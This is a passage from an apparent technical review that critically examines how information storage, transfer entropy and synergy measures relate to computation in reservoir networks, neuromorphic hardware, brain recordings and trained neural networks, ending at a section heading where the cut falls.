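According to the edge-of-chaos hypothesis, which goes back to Langton's conjecture about cellular automata, computing power peaks at the transition between order and chaos. An ordered network loses its record of past inputs too soon, and in a chaotic network irrelevant differences grow until they obscure that record. Bertschinger and Natschläger found such a peak in 2004 in networks of simple threshold units. Legenstein and Maass later explained it as a trade-off. A reservoir has to respond differently to different inputs, but if it responds too differently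 to similar ones, the output units cannot generalise. Obst and Boedecker report that the difference between a reservoir's ability to separate inputs and its ability to generalise is a good predictor of its performance on a range of tasks.

### Storage and transfer at the transition

Boedecker, Obst and colleagues (2011), in *Information processing in echo state networks at the edge of chaos*, measured storage and transfer directly as networks crossed the transition. Their reservoirs had 150 units, and they varied the spread of the random weights, with 50 networks at each setting. They used two tasks with random inputs:

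- In the memory task, each of 300 outputs had to reproduce the input from a different number of steps ago. The score adds up the squared correlations between the outputs and the correct values, so a network that reproduced the last 30 inputs perfectly and no others would score 30.
- In the second task, known as NARMA, the network had to calculate a sequence whose next value depends on its own last 30 values and on the product of the current input and the input 29 steps earlier. An error of 0 is perfect, and always guessing the average gives an error of 1.

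Average storage and transfer rose steeply near λ = 0 and had fallen steeply by about λ = 0.05. The memory score also peaked very close to the transition and then dropped. But the NARMA error was lowest (0.41) at λ = −0.081 and rose sharply to 142 at λ = −0.011, almost exactly where storage and transfer were highest.

Boedecker and colleagues suggest that the networks' memory had become too long. NARMA needs the last 30 inputs, and traces of older ones may interfere with the calculation. They also point out that ordered networks still performed quite well with little measured storage or transfer, so probably much of the storage and transfer they measured had nothing to do with the task. They conclude that neither storage nor transfer has a one-to-one relation with performance.

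The near-zero values in ordered networks may come partly from the estimator, which treated two values of a unit's activity as the same if they were within 0.2 of each other. The input weights were at most 0.1 and the inputs in the memory task lay between −1 and 1, so in a network with weak internal connections a unit's activity stays roughly between −0.1 and 0.1, and nearly all its values count as the same. Boedecker's (2011) doctoral thesis, *Echo State Network Reservoir Shaping and Information Dynamics at the Edge*, compared histories of one, two and three past steps, with a coarser resolution for the longer ones. The peak in transfer appeared each time, but it was only about a fifth as high with three steps as with one, so its location is more reliable than its height.

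Whether transfer peaks at the transition also depends on which kind of transfer entropy is measured. Lizier, Prokopenko and Zomaya had earlier studied random Boolean networks, in which binary units follow randomly chosen logical rules. Boedecker recounts that storage peaked just on the ordered side of the transition and apparent transfer just on the chaotic side. Complete transfer, which takes a unit's other sources into account, kept rising into the chaotic regime.

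### Networks evolved for a task

Matzner (2017), in *Neuroevolution on the Edge of Chaos*, repeated the experiment with reservoirs of 151 units, including one for the input, and 10 networks at each setting. Storage and transfer again peaked sharply at the transition. In the ordered networks, however, they were not close to zero and declined slowly towards the transition, which fits the suspicion about the original estimator. The range of settings with the best NARMA results ended just before the peak, and the error rose along with storage and transfer.

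Matzner then used an evolutionary algorithm to design the recurrent connections, selecting for low error on both NARMA and a version of the memory task. The algorithm ran five times, with 150 candidates in each of 2,000 generations. Almost all the evolved networks had exponents between −0.3 and 0, so evolution avoided chaotic and strongly ordered networks but did not converge on the transition to chaos. The table compares the best networks of three kinds. Selection did not use the table's last task, which was to estimate the share of recent inputs that were negative.

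| | Random, fully connected | Evolved | Random, short connections only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov exponent | −0.03 | −0.27 | −0.15 |
| Memory error | 0.263 | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| NARMA error | 0.415 | 0.412 | 0.417 |
| Error in estimating the negative share | 0.573 | 0.540 | 0.533 |

The best evolved network was much further from the transition than the best fully connected random one, and its memory error was 28 times smaller. It had 383 connections instead of more than 23,000, and all of them joined units close together in the layout. Matzner then built random networks with only short connections and a single connection from the input unit, and these did almost as well without any evolution. Choosing networks near the transition therefore works well among fully connected random networks, but the pattern of connections can matter much more.

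### Information that recurs in the input

A reservoir receives new input at every step, so its units can appear to store information that merely recurs in the input, like the unit that copied a slowly changing source. *On active information storage in input-driven systems* proposes calculating storage for an observer who already knows the current input U′:

A^U(X) = I(X⁽ᵏ⁾; X′|U′), with local value log₂ [p(x′|x⁽ᵏ⁾,u′) / p(x′|u′)].

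The paper tests this on two units. One forwards its input, and the other outputs the exclusive-or of the input and its own last output, so it has to store one bit. The input is either random or repeats its last value 70% of the time. The table gives the results in bits, using one past step.

| Unit | Input | Ordinary storage | Input-corrected storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards the input | Random | 0 | 0 |
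| Forwards the input | Repeats 70% of the time | 0.12 | 0 |
| Exclusive-or with its last output | Random | 0 | 1 |
| Exclusive-or with its last output | Repeats 70% of the time | 0 | 1 |

The corrected measure matches what each unit does, whatever the input. Ordinary storage does not approach the right value for either unit as the history gets longer, although the paper says it would. The forwarding unit's last value contains everything its past reveals about the next input, so its storage stays at 0.12 bits. With random input, the exclusive-or unit's outputs are independent coin flips, so its storage stays at 0.

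The corrected method measures storage as the information that the target's past adds once the input is known, so it leaves out redundant information between the two and includes their synergy. The ordinary method therefore counts the exclusive-or unit's one bit as transfer from the input, while the corrected method counts it as storage. Both accounts are valid, but a researcher who wants to know whether a unit has memory needs the corrected method.

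The correction works fully only for units that receive the input directly. Suppose a second unit copies the forwarding unit one step later. It also has no memory beyond that single step, but its corrected storage for the repetitive input is 0.10 bits, because the current input doesn't provide all the information that the unit's past does about the earlier input it will copy next. Most units in a reservoir receive signals that have already passed through other units, so the same error can affect them.

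Boedecker and colleagues used random inputs that were independent from step to step in both tasks, so repetition in the input cannot explain the peaks they found. Such repetition could explain some of the storage in experiments with natural or smoothly varying signals.

### Different peaks in a modular network

Storage and transfer need not peak together. In *Balanced Information Storage and Transfer in Modular Spiking Neural Networks*, Mediano and Shanahan (2018) simulated 600 networks of 1,000 spiking neurons. Each network had eight modules of 100 excitatory neurons and a pool of 200 inhibitory neurons that connected to the whole network. In each network, they moved every connection between excitatory neurons to a random target with some probability p.

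At p = 0, the modules are not directly connected. An active module excites the inhibitory neurons, which silence the other modules until the active one tires and another takes over. Storage was high in this regime because a module's recent activity predicts well whether it will stay silent or stop firing. At high p, the modules merge into one population that oscillates in unison.

Mediano and Shanahan measured transfer between each pair of modules, given the activity of all the others. Transfer was low at both extremes of p, because separate modules send each other little information, and when all modules behave alike, each one adds no information beyond what is already in the rest of the network. Transfer peaked in between, at a higher p than storage did, and storage and transfer were balanced near p = 0.3.

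At about the same point, the network came closest to a critical state, the boundary between activity that dies out and activity that spreads without limit. Researchers often identify this state by its avalanches, which are unbroken bursts of spiking. In a critical network, the number of avalanches of size s follows a power law, falling in proportion to a power of s, so there are many small avalanches and a few very large ones. Near p = 0.3, the sizes followed a power law with an exponent close to the 2 that Beggs and Plenz had found in brain tissue. But Mediano and Shanahan gave the network no task, so their results don't show whether the balance improves performance.

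### Easy and hard tasks on a chip

Cramer, Stöckel and colleagues (2020), in *Control of criticality and computation in spiking neuromorphic networks with plasticity*, tested performance on tasks of graded difficulty. They used a neuromorphic chip, whose circuits imitate neurons, with 32 neurons that each received 32 connections. Some connections brought in external spikes and the rest came from other neurons on the chip. A learning rule adjusted all the connections to keep the neurons firing at a steady rate. When fewer connections carried external input, the internal connections grew stronger and the network moved closer to the critical state, where each spike triggers one more on average.

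Cramer and colleagues then fixed the connections and trained a simple classifier on the activity of 16 neurons. The classifier had to report how many of the last n time steps contained an input spike (the sum task) or whether that number was odd (the parity task). They scored it by the mutual information between its answers and the correct ones.

Being near the critical state helped only with the harder tasks. Networks did best on the 5-step sum task when they were far from it, and on the 25-step sum task when they were close. Parity, which can't be computed as a weighted sum of the inputs, benefited more from criticality than the sum did, but the best state still depended on the task's length. Networks in which 80% of the connections carried input did better on 5-step parity than networks with 30%, which were closer to the critical state, but worse on 15-step parity. When Cramer and colleagues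 switched a network between these two settings, it took about 50 updates of its connections to move away from the critical state and about 500 to move towards it.

Storage and transfer, in contrast, rose steadily as the networks approached the critical state, so ranking the networks by either one would have given the same order for every task. All the parts of the partial information decomposition, which Cramer and colleagues calculated with the BROJA measure, also rose steadily. Redundant and synergistic information were each about ten times as large as unique information. Redundancy was the largest part near the critical state, so some of the extra storage was information that other neurons also supplied.

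A different measurement does explain the results. Cramer and colleagues calculated how much information a neuron's activity gave about the input at each delay. Far from the critical state, neurons gave more information about very recent input but lost it after about 20 milliseconds. Close to it, they gave less about recent input but kept some for about 60 milliseconds. The total over all delays hardly changed, so in single neurons, approaching the critical state spread the information over a longer period. This improves performance when the task needs old inputs and worsens it otherwise.

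### Networks of nanowires

The results that best support the hypothesis come from Zhu, Hochstetter and colleagues (2021), in *Information dynamics in neuromorphic nanowire networks*. Using a model based on real devices, they simulated a network of tiny, randomly placed, overlapping metal wires. Each overlap is a junction whose resistance depends on the voltages it has received, so it works somewhat like a synapse. The main network had 100 wires and 261 junctions. When they applied a varying voltage, junctions switched to low resistance one after another until, at 1.22 seconds, the first conducting path crossed the network. They call this moment activation and consider it similar to a critical point.

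Transfer entropy between wires peaked around activation and then fell. It was often high across junctions just before they switched, and it tended to be highest across the junctions that carry most of the current between different parts of the network. Storage also rose sharply at activation but stayed high afterwards. Some of that later storage may reflect the input voltage, which was smooth and so predictable from its recent values, and which reached the wires through well-conducting junctions after activation.

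Zhu and colleagues saved the state of the network every 0.05 seconds and started two tasks from each saved state. One was the memory task, and the other required the network to transform an incoming wave into a different shape. The network performed best on both when it started at or near its activation state, where storage during the memory task and transfer during the wave task also peaked. In further tests, memory improved with the number of junctions until each wire had about 20 connections, stayed level up to about 70, and then declined.

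This agreement is closer than in the other studies, but it rests on two tasks, and neither has an easy version on which the network might do better away from activation. Other quantities were also highest around activation, including how far the network's response departs from a linear function of its input. The results therefore cannot show that storage and transfer, rather than one of these other properties, are responsible for the good performance.

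### What the measures can predict without a task

The studies of reservoirs, the chip and the nanowires share this difficulty because in each, the researchers varied one setting, such as the size of the weights or the share of external input, and several properties of the network changed together. Any quantity that changes sharply near the transition will correlate with any performance that peaks nearby. The correlations do support the modest claim that, among random networks of one design, high storage and transfer are a sign that a network is close to its transition, where it retains inputs for longer, which helps with tasks that need old inputs.

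A network can remember its inputs without high storage. Suppose 150 binary units stand in a row, each copying the one before it, and the first receives random bits. The row holds the last 150 inputs perfectly, which is about the most that 150 units can achieve on the memory task. But each unit's past gives no information about its next value, so every unit stores 0 bits, with or without the input correction. A unit that alternates between 0 and 1 whatever the input is stores 1 bit but carries no information about the input. Real reservoirs can come close to this row of copying units. In his thesis, Boedecker connected each unit to exactly one other, which produces rings that pass signals along in the same way, and these networks remembered much more than ordinary random ones.

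Storage and transfer may measure capacity, in which case a network with high capacity could still do badly on a task that needs little of it. Boedecker and colleagues and Cramer and colleagues both interpret their results this way. But if every poor result can be explained like this, no single task can count against the hypothesis that more storage and transfer mean better computation. A better test would compare networks with the same Lyapunov exponent but different storage and transfer, and score them on many tasks at once. Obst and Boedecker describe a suitable score by Dambre and colleagues, which measures how well a simple readout can reconstruct a range of functions of past inputs, including nonlinear ones. If storage and transfer failed to predict that score, they would not help predict performance beyond what the exponent already does. Matzner's evolved networks offer another test.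 If they turned out to have less storage and transfer than the random networks they outperformed, that would also count against the hypothesis.

Measures that take the task into account may be more useful for improving networks. Boedecker's thesis describes a method that first calculates the transfer entropy from a network's input to its target output, and finds the number of past inputs beyond which adding more doesn't increase it. The method then lengthens or shortens each unit's own memory according to whether the transfer through that unit, measured over that many inputs, has risen or fallen. In 50 runs with 40-unit reservoirs predicting a chaotic signal, the adjustment reduced the average squared error from 0.45 to 0.08 millionths and improved the network in 48 runs. Boedecker compared these networks only with unadjusted ones, so some of the improvement may have come from longer memories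 in general rather than from this rule for setting them.

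## Storage and transfer in brain recordings

Researchers can score an artificial network on any task, but a neuroscientist often has only a recording of an animal at rest or under anaesthesia. Measures of storage and transfer can describe such a recording without a task, but so can simpler statistics, such as the power in each frequency band or the autocorrelation decay time (how long a signal stays correlated with its own past). Measuring storage and transfer takes more data and computing, so it is worth doing only if it reveals something the simpler statistics miss.

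### Surprise in a cat's visual cortex

Wibral, Lizier and colleagues (2014), in *Local active information storage as a tool to understand distributed neural information*, mapped local storage in one anaesthetised cat. They applied a voltage-sensitive dye to area 18, a visual area, and filmed it at 150 frames per second. In each trial, the cat was shown a grey screen for one second, then randomly placed dots all moving in the same direction for another second. They analysed eight trials for each of seven directions. Each pixel's history was ten past values spread over about 133 milliseconds. To get enough samples, they treated all 67 × 137 pixels as interchangeable, like the cells of a cellular automaton.

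Local storage was close to zero before the dots appeared. About 40 milliseconds afterwards it turned negative at many pixels, because their past activity wrongly predicted that the quiet baseline would continue. From about 200 milliseconds until the end of the trial, storage stayed above baseline in patches whose position depended on the direction of movement.

Wibral and colleagues argue that the later rise does not reflect repetition in the input, because randomly placed dots stimulate each neuron in a random sequence. But a visual neuron responds to an area, so one dot can drive it for longer than the dot takes to pass a single point, which is 14 milliseconds for a dot 0.23 degrees wide moving at 16 degrees per second.

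Some of the measured storage may reflect only which half of the trial it was, as with the two coins whose bias changed halfway through a recording. Wibral and colleagues estimated the probabilities from both seconds of each trial together, so high past activity at a pixel indicated that the dots were on and that activity would probably stay high. They defend this pooling by arguing that a brain area receiving these signals would learn their statistics over a long time. If so, the measure describes what that area could predict, which need not involve any memory in the recorded tissue.

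Storage was also highest where activity was highest, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.71 late in the trial. Their estimator can produce this pattern by itself, because it measures storage more easily in signals with a larger range. They argue that this bias cannot dominate, because the correlation was negative before the dots appeared (−0.27 to −0.58). The best evidence that measuring storage adds something to measuring raw activity is that, for three directions, storage was still rising near the end of the trial while activity declined.

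### Testing predictive coding

Wibral, Lizier and Priesemann proposed a test of predictive coding based on the moments when storage in a neuron's inputs is negative. They take high transfer from the neuron at those moments as a sign of prediction errors, but the test can be misleading.

Suppose a neuron's input is the binary sequence that flips 10% of the time, and the neuron fires only when its input flips. If a target neuron copies this firing exactly, it receives log₂(1/0.1), or 3.32 bits, at each flip and log₂(1/0.9), or 0.15 bits, otherwise. Transfer is therefore high when the input is surprising, as the test requires.

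A neuron that only relays the input gives the same result. Its target's last value predicts the next one with 90% probability, so the target again receives 3.32 bits at a flip and 0.15 bits otherwise.

| Neuron | Transfer when the input keeps its value (bits) | Transfer when the input flips (bits) | Neuron's own storage (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires only when the input flips | 0.15 | 3.32 | 0 |
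| Relays the input | 0.15 | 3.32 | 0.531 |

The test would therefore misclassify a relay as a neuron that signals errors, because transfer entropy leaves out whatever the target's own past already predicts. Measuring the neuron's own storage as well would distinguish the two. The cat recording supplies only part of the test, since Wibral and colleagues measured storage but not transfer.

### Predictable signals in autism

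Predictive coding also motivated a study of autism. Some theories hold that autistic people rely less on prior expectations, and others that their senses deliver more precise signals. Gómez, Lizier and colleagues (2014) reasoned in *Reduced predictable information in brain signals in autism spectrum disorder* that less noisy signals should raise storage. They used magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head, to record 10 autistic adults and 14 matched controls. The participants judged whether degraded black-and-white pictures showed a face. The researchers analyzed the second before each picture, at 12 brain locations that responded to the pictures.

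After correction for multiple tests, storage was significantly lower in the autistic group at only one location, in the right hippocampus. The threshold allowed an average of 10% of reported differences to be false. The group's median was lower at 11 of the 12 locations, but these results are not independent because they all come from the same 24 people. The hippocampus lies deep in the brain, where MEG is less precise, and Gómez and colleagues accept that some of the signal may come from the nearby amygdala. They call the work a pilot study.

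Lower storage can mean that a signal is less varied, less predictable or both. Extra random noise in one group's recordings would also lower storage. Gómez and colleagues favour weaker expectations as the explanation, because more precise senses should raise storage.

They also checked whether simpler statistics would have given the same result. Storage in the hippocampus did not correlate significantly with power in any of four frequency bands after correction. Storage had a correlation of −0.43 with the autocorrelation decay time, which they took to suggest that it partly reflects ordinary linear memory. But a longer linear memory should normally raise storage, which would make the correlation positive.

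A later, larger MEG study of 19 autistic and 19 neurotypical people aged 14 to 27, recorded at rest, also found lower storage in the autistic group. The difference extended across the whole brain and was clearest in posterior parts of the default mode network, a set of regions active at rest. In those parts, storage correlated positively with two simpler statistics, the autocorrelation decay time and power between roughly 8 and 30 Hz. The study therefore supports the reduction in storage more than the claim that simpler statistics would miss it.

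Functional MRI studies of autism give mixed results. Watanabe, Rees and Masuda (2019), in *Atypical intrinsic neural timescale in autism*, used only autocorrelation and found that signals in sensory and visual areas had shorter timescales in autistic adults, and shorter still in those with more severe autism. *BOLD signal variability and complexity in children and adolescents* reports no significant difference in the variability or complexity of resting signals between young people with and without autism. These results need not agree with the MEG findings, because functional MRI follows changes in blood oxygen over seconds, while the MEG analysis by Gómez and colleagues included only 33 milliseconds of history.

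### Less transfer under anaesthesia

Several earlier studies had found that anaesthesia reduces transfer entropy between distant brain areas, and many interpreted this as a break in the coupling between them. Wollstadt, Sellers and colleagues (2017), in *Breakdown of local information processing may underlie isoflurane anesthesia effects*, pointed out that when a source contains less information, less can be transferred, even if the coupling is unchanged. For example, if a target perfectly copies a binary source that behaves like a fair coin, the transfer entropy is 1 bit. If the source instead fires in a random 10% of time bins, the transfer entropy is 0.469 bits. It is also 0.469 bits if the source fires half of the time but keeps its last value 90% of the time, because the target's own past already predicts the rest of the 1 bit.

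Wollstadt and colleagues recorded voltages in the primary visual cortex and the prefrontal cortex of two ferrets given 0%, 0.5% or 1% isoflurane, an inhaled anaesthetic. If transfer dropped because the source had less information, entropy should fall most in the area that sends along the path that weakened most, whereas if the connection was broken, it should fall most in the area that receives along that path.

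Transfer fell in both directions, but more from prefrontal to visual cortex than the reverse. Entropy also fell in both areas, and more in prefrontal cortex, as we would expect if prefrontal cortex sent less because it had less information to send. Storage rose, meaning the signals became easier to predict from their own past, which would further reduce the information available to transfer.

The difference between directions is less well supported than the overall drop. It was significant in one ferret (p = 0.005) but not in the other (p = 0.25), although a test that treated every short stretch of recording separately found it in both. With another estimator, it was not significant in either animal (p = 0.66 and p = 0.06). Wollstadt and colleagues report standardised values because each measure has a different bias, so the values do not show how much of the lost transfer could be due to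 the loss of entropy. An unrecorded area such as the thalamus could also drive both recorded areas and produce measured transfer between them.

In a simulation that held the coupling constant, reducing the source's entropy reduced the transfer entropy. Lower source entropy could therefore explain the ferret results, but the simulation does not show that it does. Pharmacology gives this explanation some independent support, because isoflurane acts on receptors in local circuits and there is little evidence that it directly inhibits the synapses that carry most long-range signals in the cortex. An experimenter could test the explanation by imposing the same activity on the prefrontal cortex of an awake and an anaesthetised animal and comparing the responses in visual cortex. Wollstadt and colleagues call for interventions but did not perform any.

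The study also found a problem with some earlier comparisons, which had assumed the same delay in both directions. In one recording, the direction with the greater transfer depended on the delays chosen. Wollstadt and colleagues estimated the delay for each direction separately and found averages of 4 to 7 milliseconds.

Autocorrelation explained less than 10% of the variance in the storage estimates, and power in any one frequency band explained less than 16%. But random error in the estimates also counts as unexplained variance, so a weak correlation with these simple statistics does not prove that the new measure contains useful information.

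### Storage by layer and rhythm

Pinzuti, Wollstadt and colleagues (2023), in *Information theoretic evidence for layer- and frequency-specific changes in cortical information processing*, provide better evidence that storage can reveal something power does not. They analysed recordings from different layers of the same two cortical areas, again in two ferrets, and measured storage but not transfer. To measure a frequency band's contribution to storage, they split the signal into bands, shuffled that band in time, rebuilt the signal and calculated how much storage dropped.

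Total storage rose with isoflurane in the deep and middle layers of prefrontal cortex but hardly changed in the superficial layers. In visual cortex, storage fell at 0.5% and 0.75% isoflurane and rose at 1% in every layer. The ferrets had already stopped responding at 0.5%, so a general rise in storage cannot explain unresponsiveness. The anaesthetised animals also received the sedative xylazine, which may explain some of the difference from the awake state.

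Total storage combined opposite changes in different frequency bands. The contribution of frequencies below 4 Hz rose as the anaesthesia deepened. Between 8 and 15 Hz, power in the deep prefrontal layers rose while the contribution to storage fell. This rhythm had become stronger but less regular, and measuring power alone would have missed the second change.

Pinzuti and colleagues reproduced the effect with three artificial signals that had similar power between 8 and 15 Hz. A steady wave had high storage, while randomly spaced bursts and a single burst had much less. They also examined the timing of real bursts with standard methods and found that, at 0.75% and 1%, the bursts might have been occurring at random. These methods could therefore have revealed the irregularity without the storage measure, but the mismatch between power and storage gave the team a reason to look for it.

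Pinzuti and colleagues also tentatively interpret the frequency bands in terms of predictive coding, in which fast gamma rhythms (above about 30 Hz) may carry prediction errors and slower alpha and beta rhythms may carry predictions. Gamma activity contributed less to storage than alpha and beta activity, as expected if errors are unpredictable. Testing this interpretation would also require measuring transfer between the layers.

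### Changing neural gain in a whole-brain model

Transfer can also change while the wiring and coupling strength stay the same. In *Transitions in information processing dynamics at the whole-brain network level*, Li, Han and colleagues (2019) simulated brain regions as noisy oscillators joined by 1,494 directed connections from a map of the brain's white matter. They varied how steeply each region responds to its input (its gain) and how large the response can be (its excitability). Chemicals such as noradrenaline may adjust both in a living brain.

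At low gain and intermediate excitability, regions stored a lot of information and transferred almost none. Above a sharp boundary, the regions synchronised, and transfer rose while storage fell, although storage remained at least ten times as large as transfer throughout. In reservoir networks, by contrast, both had peaked at the boundary.

Most of the transfer in the synchronised state was redundant. Conditioning on a region's other inputs reduced the transfer from each source by a factor of about ten. Only 38 connections joined the two hemispheres, yet pairs of regions in opposite hemispheres accounted for nearly half of the significant transfer. Many of these pairs had no direct connection, so a map of transfer would not accurately show how the model's regions are connected.

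The model shows that transfer can change without a change in anatomy. However, gain changes how strongly a region responds to a given input, so an experimenter who imposed activity on one region would also measure a different effect on the others. A gain change is therefore a different explanation from a loss of information at the source. Li and colleagues suggest that the storage-dominated state suits tasks such as motor learning and the transfer-dominated state suits tasks such as working memory, but the simulated brain performed no task. Their estimator also assumed linear relations between regions, so it may have missed some strongly nonlinear ones.

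### Cultured neurons as they mature

Cultures of living neurons let researchers follow a whole network from its first connections. In 2017, Wibral and colleagues measured information modification, defined as synergy, in one culture of about 50,000 rat neurons recorded on five days between days 7 and 34. They decomposed the information that two electrodes' past activity gave about the next activity of one of them, for all 240 ordered pairs of 16 electrodes.

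In the first two weeks, the measured information was small (usually under 0.001 bits) and came mostly from an electrode's own past. Synergy's share then grew, but it later fell as redundancy became dominant. The number of bursts that spread across the whole system rose from 0 in the first two recordings to 7, 50 and then 73. When all the neurons fire together, their pasts give the same information, so combining them adds little.

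Wibral and colleagues expected this course from what was already known about such cultures, and they present the result as a check on the measure. Counting the bursts would have been enough to reveal the growing synchrony. The neurons may have kept their ability to combine signals even as synergy fell, because synergy also depends on the inputs. An exclusive-or gate, for example, has no synergy when one of its inputs is always 0, although the gate has not changed. Wibral and colleagues suggest defining a modification capacity, the largest synergy a mechanism could produce with any inputs, but they did not calculate it for the culture.

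*Early lock-in of structured and specialised information flows during neural development* (Shorten, Priesemann and colleagues, 2022) measured transfer in 11 cultures from the same public dataset. In four cultures that it describes in detail, no pair of electrodes had significant transfer on the first recording day. By the last day, between 1,263 and 2,166 of the 3,422 possible directed pairs had significant transfer, and the average transfer had risen from zero to between 0.06 and 0.10 nats per second.

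Once the pattern appeared, pairs with relatively high transfer on one day tended to have relatively high transfer later. The correlation between the last two recordings that could be compared was positive and significant in every culture analysed. Electrodes also took on lasting roles during bursts as senders, receivers or intermediaries, usually in line with their position in the order of firing. A simulated network that strengthened or weakened its connections according to the timing of spikes developed similarly.

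One explanation is that the connections become fixed early. Another is that the electrodes stay in place, so a pair that is close together, or near unusually active neurons, may show high transfer on every day. Many of the connections may also be indirect, since most disappeared when Shorten and colleagues later applied the multivariate method to these recordings. The locked-in pattern may therefore partly reflect the stable order in which bursts spread.

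### A psychedelic drug in cortical slices

In *The serotonergic psychedelic N,N-dipropyltryptamine alters information-processing dynamics*, Varley, Havert and colleagues (2024) recorded 11 cultured slices of rat cortex for an hour before adding the psychedelic drug DPT, an hour with the drug, and an hour after washing it out. The table gives averages for neurons that were active throughout. The effect size is the difference between the hour with the drug and the hour before it, in standard deviations.

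| Measure | Before | With DPT | After washout | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (logarithm) | −2.57 | −2.29 | −2.58 | 0.32 |
| How far back a neuron's memory reaches (ms) | 4.47 | 4.04 | 4.82 | 0.41 |
| Incoming transfer (logarithm) | −14.79 | −16.15 | −14.91 | 0.30 |
| Number of incoming connections | 8.08 | 8.71 | 8.27 | 0.34 |
| Synergy from pairs of inputs (logarithm) | −33.21 | −35.54 | −32.24 | 0.16 |

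In the slices, firing became more varied, and each neuron received less information through a larger number of weaker connections. Transfer also fell in the anaesthetised ferrets, but so did the entropy of the sources. Entropy rose in the slices, so a shortage of information at the source does not explain falling transfer in general.

Varley and colleagues divided storage, transfer and synergy by each neuron's entropy to correct for differences in firing rate. Storage did not change significantly by this measure, but entropy rose, so storage in bits probably rose slightly. The division also exaggerates the fall in transfer, although transfer fell much more than entropy rose.

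All these effects are small to moderate. The p-values, some below 10⁻³⁰, come from pooling the neurons of all 11 slices as if they were independent. Memory reached further back after the washout than before the drug, so some of the changes may reflect drift during the three hours. The search for memory stopped at 5 milliseconds, so it would have missed any longer storage. Varley and colleagues tested no other drug, so the changes may not be specific to psychedelics.

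### Synergy across the human brain

The drop in synergy surprised Varley and colleagues, because earlier whole-brain studies had linked a loss of synergy to reduced consciousness. The best-known map of synergy in the human brain comes from Luppi, Mediano and colleagues (2022), in *A synergistic core for human brain evolution and cognition*. They applied integrated information decomposition to resting functional MRI recordings of 100 volunteers. For every pair of regions, they calculated how much information was redundant in both the past and the future, and how much was synergistic in both. They then ranked the regions by how much of each kind of information they had with the others.

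Sensory and motor regions ranked high for redundancy. Regions of association cortex, which combine signals from several senses and support abstract thought, ranked high for synergy. They form the "synergistic core" that researchers later looked for in language models. Synergy also made up a larger share of the information in human brains than in macaque brains. Measures of storage and transfer could not have produced this map, because each mixes redundant and synergistic information.

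The ranking depends on the redundancy function, however. Luppi and colleagues used the shortcut of setting redundancy to the smallest of the amounts of information involved. If two independent regions each follow the binary sequence that flips 10% of the time, each stores 0.531 bits and the pair stores 1.06 bits. The shortcut assigns 1.06 bits to information that is synergistic in both past and future, even though neither region affects the other. The remaining parts, some of them negative, sum to zero.

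A region that is predictable from its own past but only weakly related to other regions can therefore rank high for synergy without combining any information. Comparing the results with surrogate recordings that keep each region's own rhythm but remove its relation to the others would show how much of the core remains after accounting for this effect.

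## Information measures in trained networks and language models

Researchers can test whether information measures identify the parts of an artificial network that matter by silencing any unit, retraining any connection and repeating the experiment on the same inputs. Neuroscientists who find synergy in a person's association cortex cannot silence that region to see what it contributes. Before measuring storage or transfer in an artificial network, though, researchers have to decide what counts as the past.

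### What counts as the past

An artificial network offers several candidates for the past, and each gives transfer entropy a different meaning.

| The past is | Transfer from one unit to another shows | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The previous input | Whether one unit's response to an input predicts another unit's response to the next input | The true value is 0 if the inputs come in random order |
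| An earlier layer | What a unit in one layer adds to a prediction of a later one | Most units have no earlier value of their own |
| An earlier training step | Whether a change in one unit predicts a later change in another | Both units follow the same error signal |
| The previous token | Whether a unit's activity at one token predicts another unit's activity at the next | The influence may pass through the text itself |

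In a feed-forward network, a unit takes one value for each input. If earlier layers count as the past, the unit has no past value to condition on, and transfer entropy reduces to the mutual information between layers, the quantity at issue in the information-plane dispute. In a transformer, a token's running total in the residual stream before a layer can serve as its past. The transfer from another token is then the information an attention head adds from that token that the total did not already contain. This is close to Schreiber's definition, but each total is a high-dimensional vector, so the transfer is very hard to estimate.

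Early studies treated the order of the inputs as time. Herzog, Tetzlaff and Wörgötter (2017), in *Transfer entropy-based feedback improves performance in artificial neural networks*, trained AlexNet, an eight-layer image classifier, on small pictures in ten classes. They recorded which units responded to each picture and calculated the transfer entropy between units in different layers, using responses to the previous picture as the past. Wherever the value fell below a threshold, they added a weak feedback connection. Accuracy rose from 85.5% to 94.62%. Shuffling the feedback weights reduced it to 18.3%, so the pattern of feedback mattered.

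Transfer entropy probably does not explain the improvement. Once training ends, a unit's response depends only on the current picture. If successive pictures are unrelated, the source's response to one picture does not help predict the target's response to the next, and the transfer entropy is 0 however strongly the two units are connected. Herzog and colleagues report an average of 0.8, out of a maximum of 1 bit for a binary target, so either the order of the pictures carried information or the calculation differed from the formula. They also calculated the values on the complete dataset, sorted by the correct labels, so the test pictures helped to determine the feedback.

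Moldovan, Cataron and Andonie (2021), in *Learning in Feedforward Neural Networks Accelerated by Transfer Entropy*, first published in 2020, used transfer entropy during training instead. They changed each weight w by

Δw = −η (∂C/∂w)(1 − te),

where C is the network's error, η is the learning rate and te is the transfer entropy between the two units that the weight connects. The past is the previous training example, and the examples come in random order. On the exclusive-or problem, the method needed an average of about 62 passes through the data, compared with about 250 for ordinary training. On ten standard datasets, it needed fewer passes every time, but its accuracy was higher on six and lower on four.

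The values of te were sometimes negative and sometimes close to 6 or −6, although the average transfer to a binary target must lie between 0 and 1 bit. A value of −6 makes the step seven times as large, and a value of 6 reverses it and makes it five times as large. The method may therefore work as an erratic adjustment of the learning rate. Moldovan and colleagues also sped up ordinary training on exclusive-or by raising the learning rate.

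The same group extended the idea to image classifiers in *Learning in Convolutional Neural Networks Accelerated by Transfer Entropy* (Moldovan, Caţaron and Andonie, 2024; first published in 2021). They multiplied the weights of the last two layers by the identity matrix minus a matrix of transfer entropies. Training reached the target accuracy in fewer passes through the data on four of five datasets and in the same number on the fifth. It took longer overall on four of the five, and on one it took 10,550 seconds instead of 492. When they applied the method to the convolutional layers, which detect local features, training diverged. Using a random 10% of the neuron pairs was enough to improve accuracy, which suggests that the benefit did not depend on finding particular important connections. Moldovan and colleagues describe the effect as smoothing. Shrinking weights slightly at every step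 is a standard way to stabilise training, and it needs no measure of information.

Transfer entropy is easier to interpret when the data has a real time order, as language does. Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, treat the turns of a conversation as time steps. They use a language model to predict one speaker's next words, then repeat the prediction while blocking the model's attention from those words to the other speaker's earlier ones. The difference between the log-probabilities of the words in the two cases estimates the transfer. In 300 conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to charity, the transfer was 1.70 bits per token from persuader to listener and 0.05 in the other direction. These results describe the speakers rather than the language model, which is used only to measure the transfer.

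### Information relays and a knockout test

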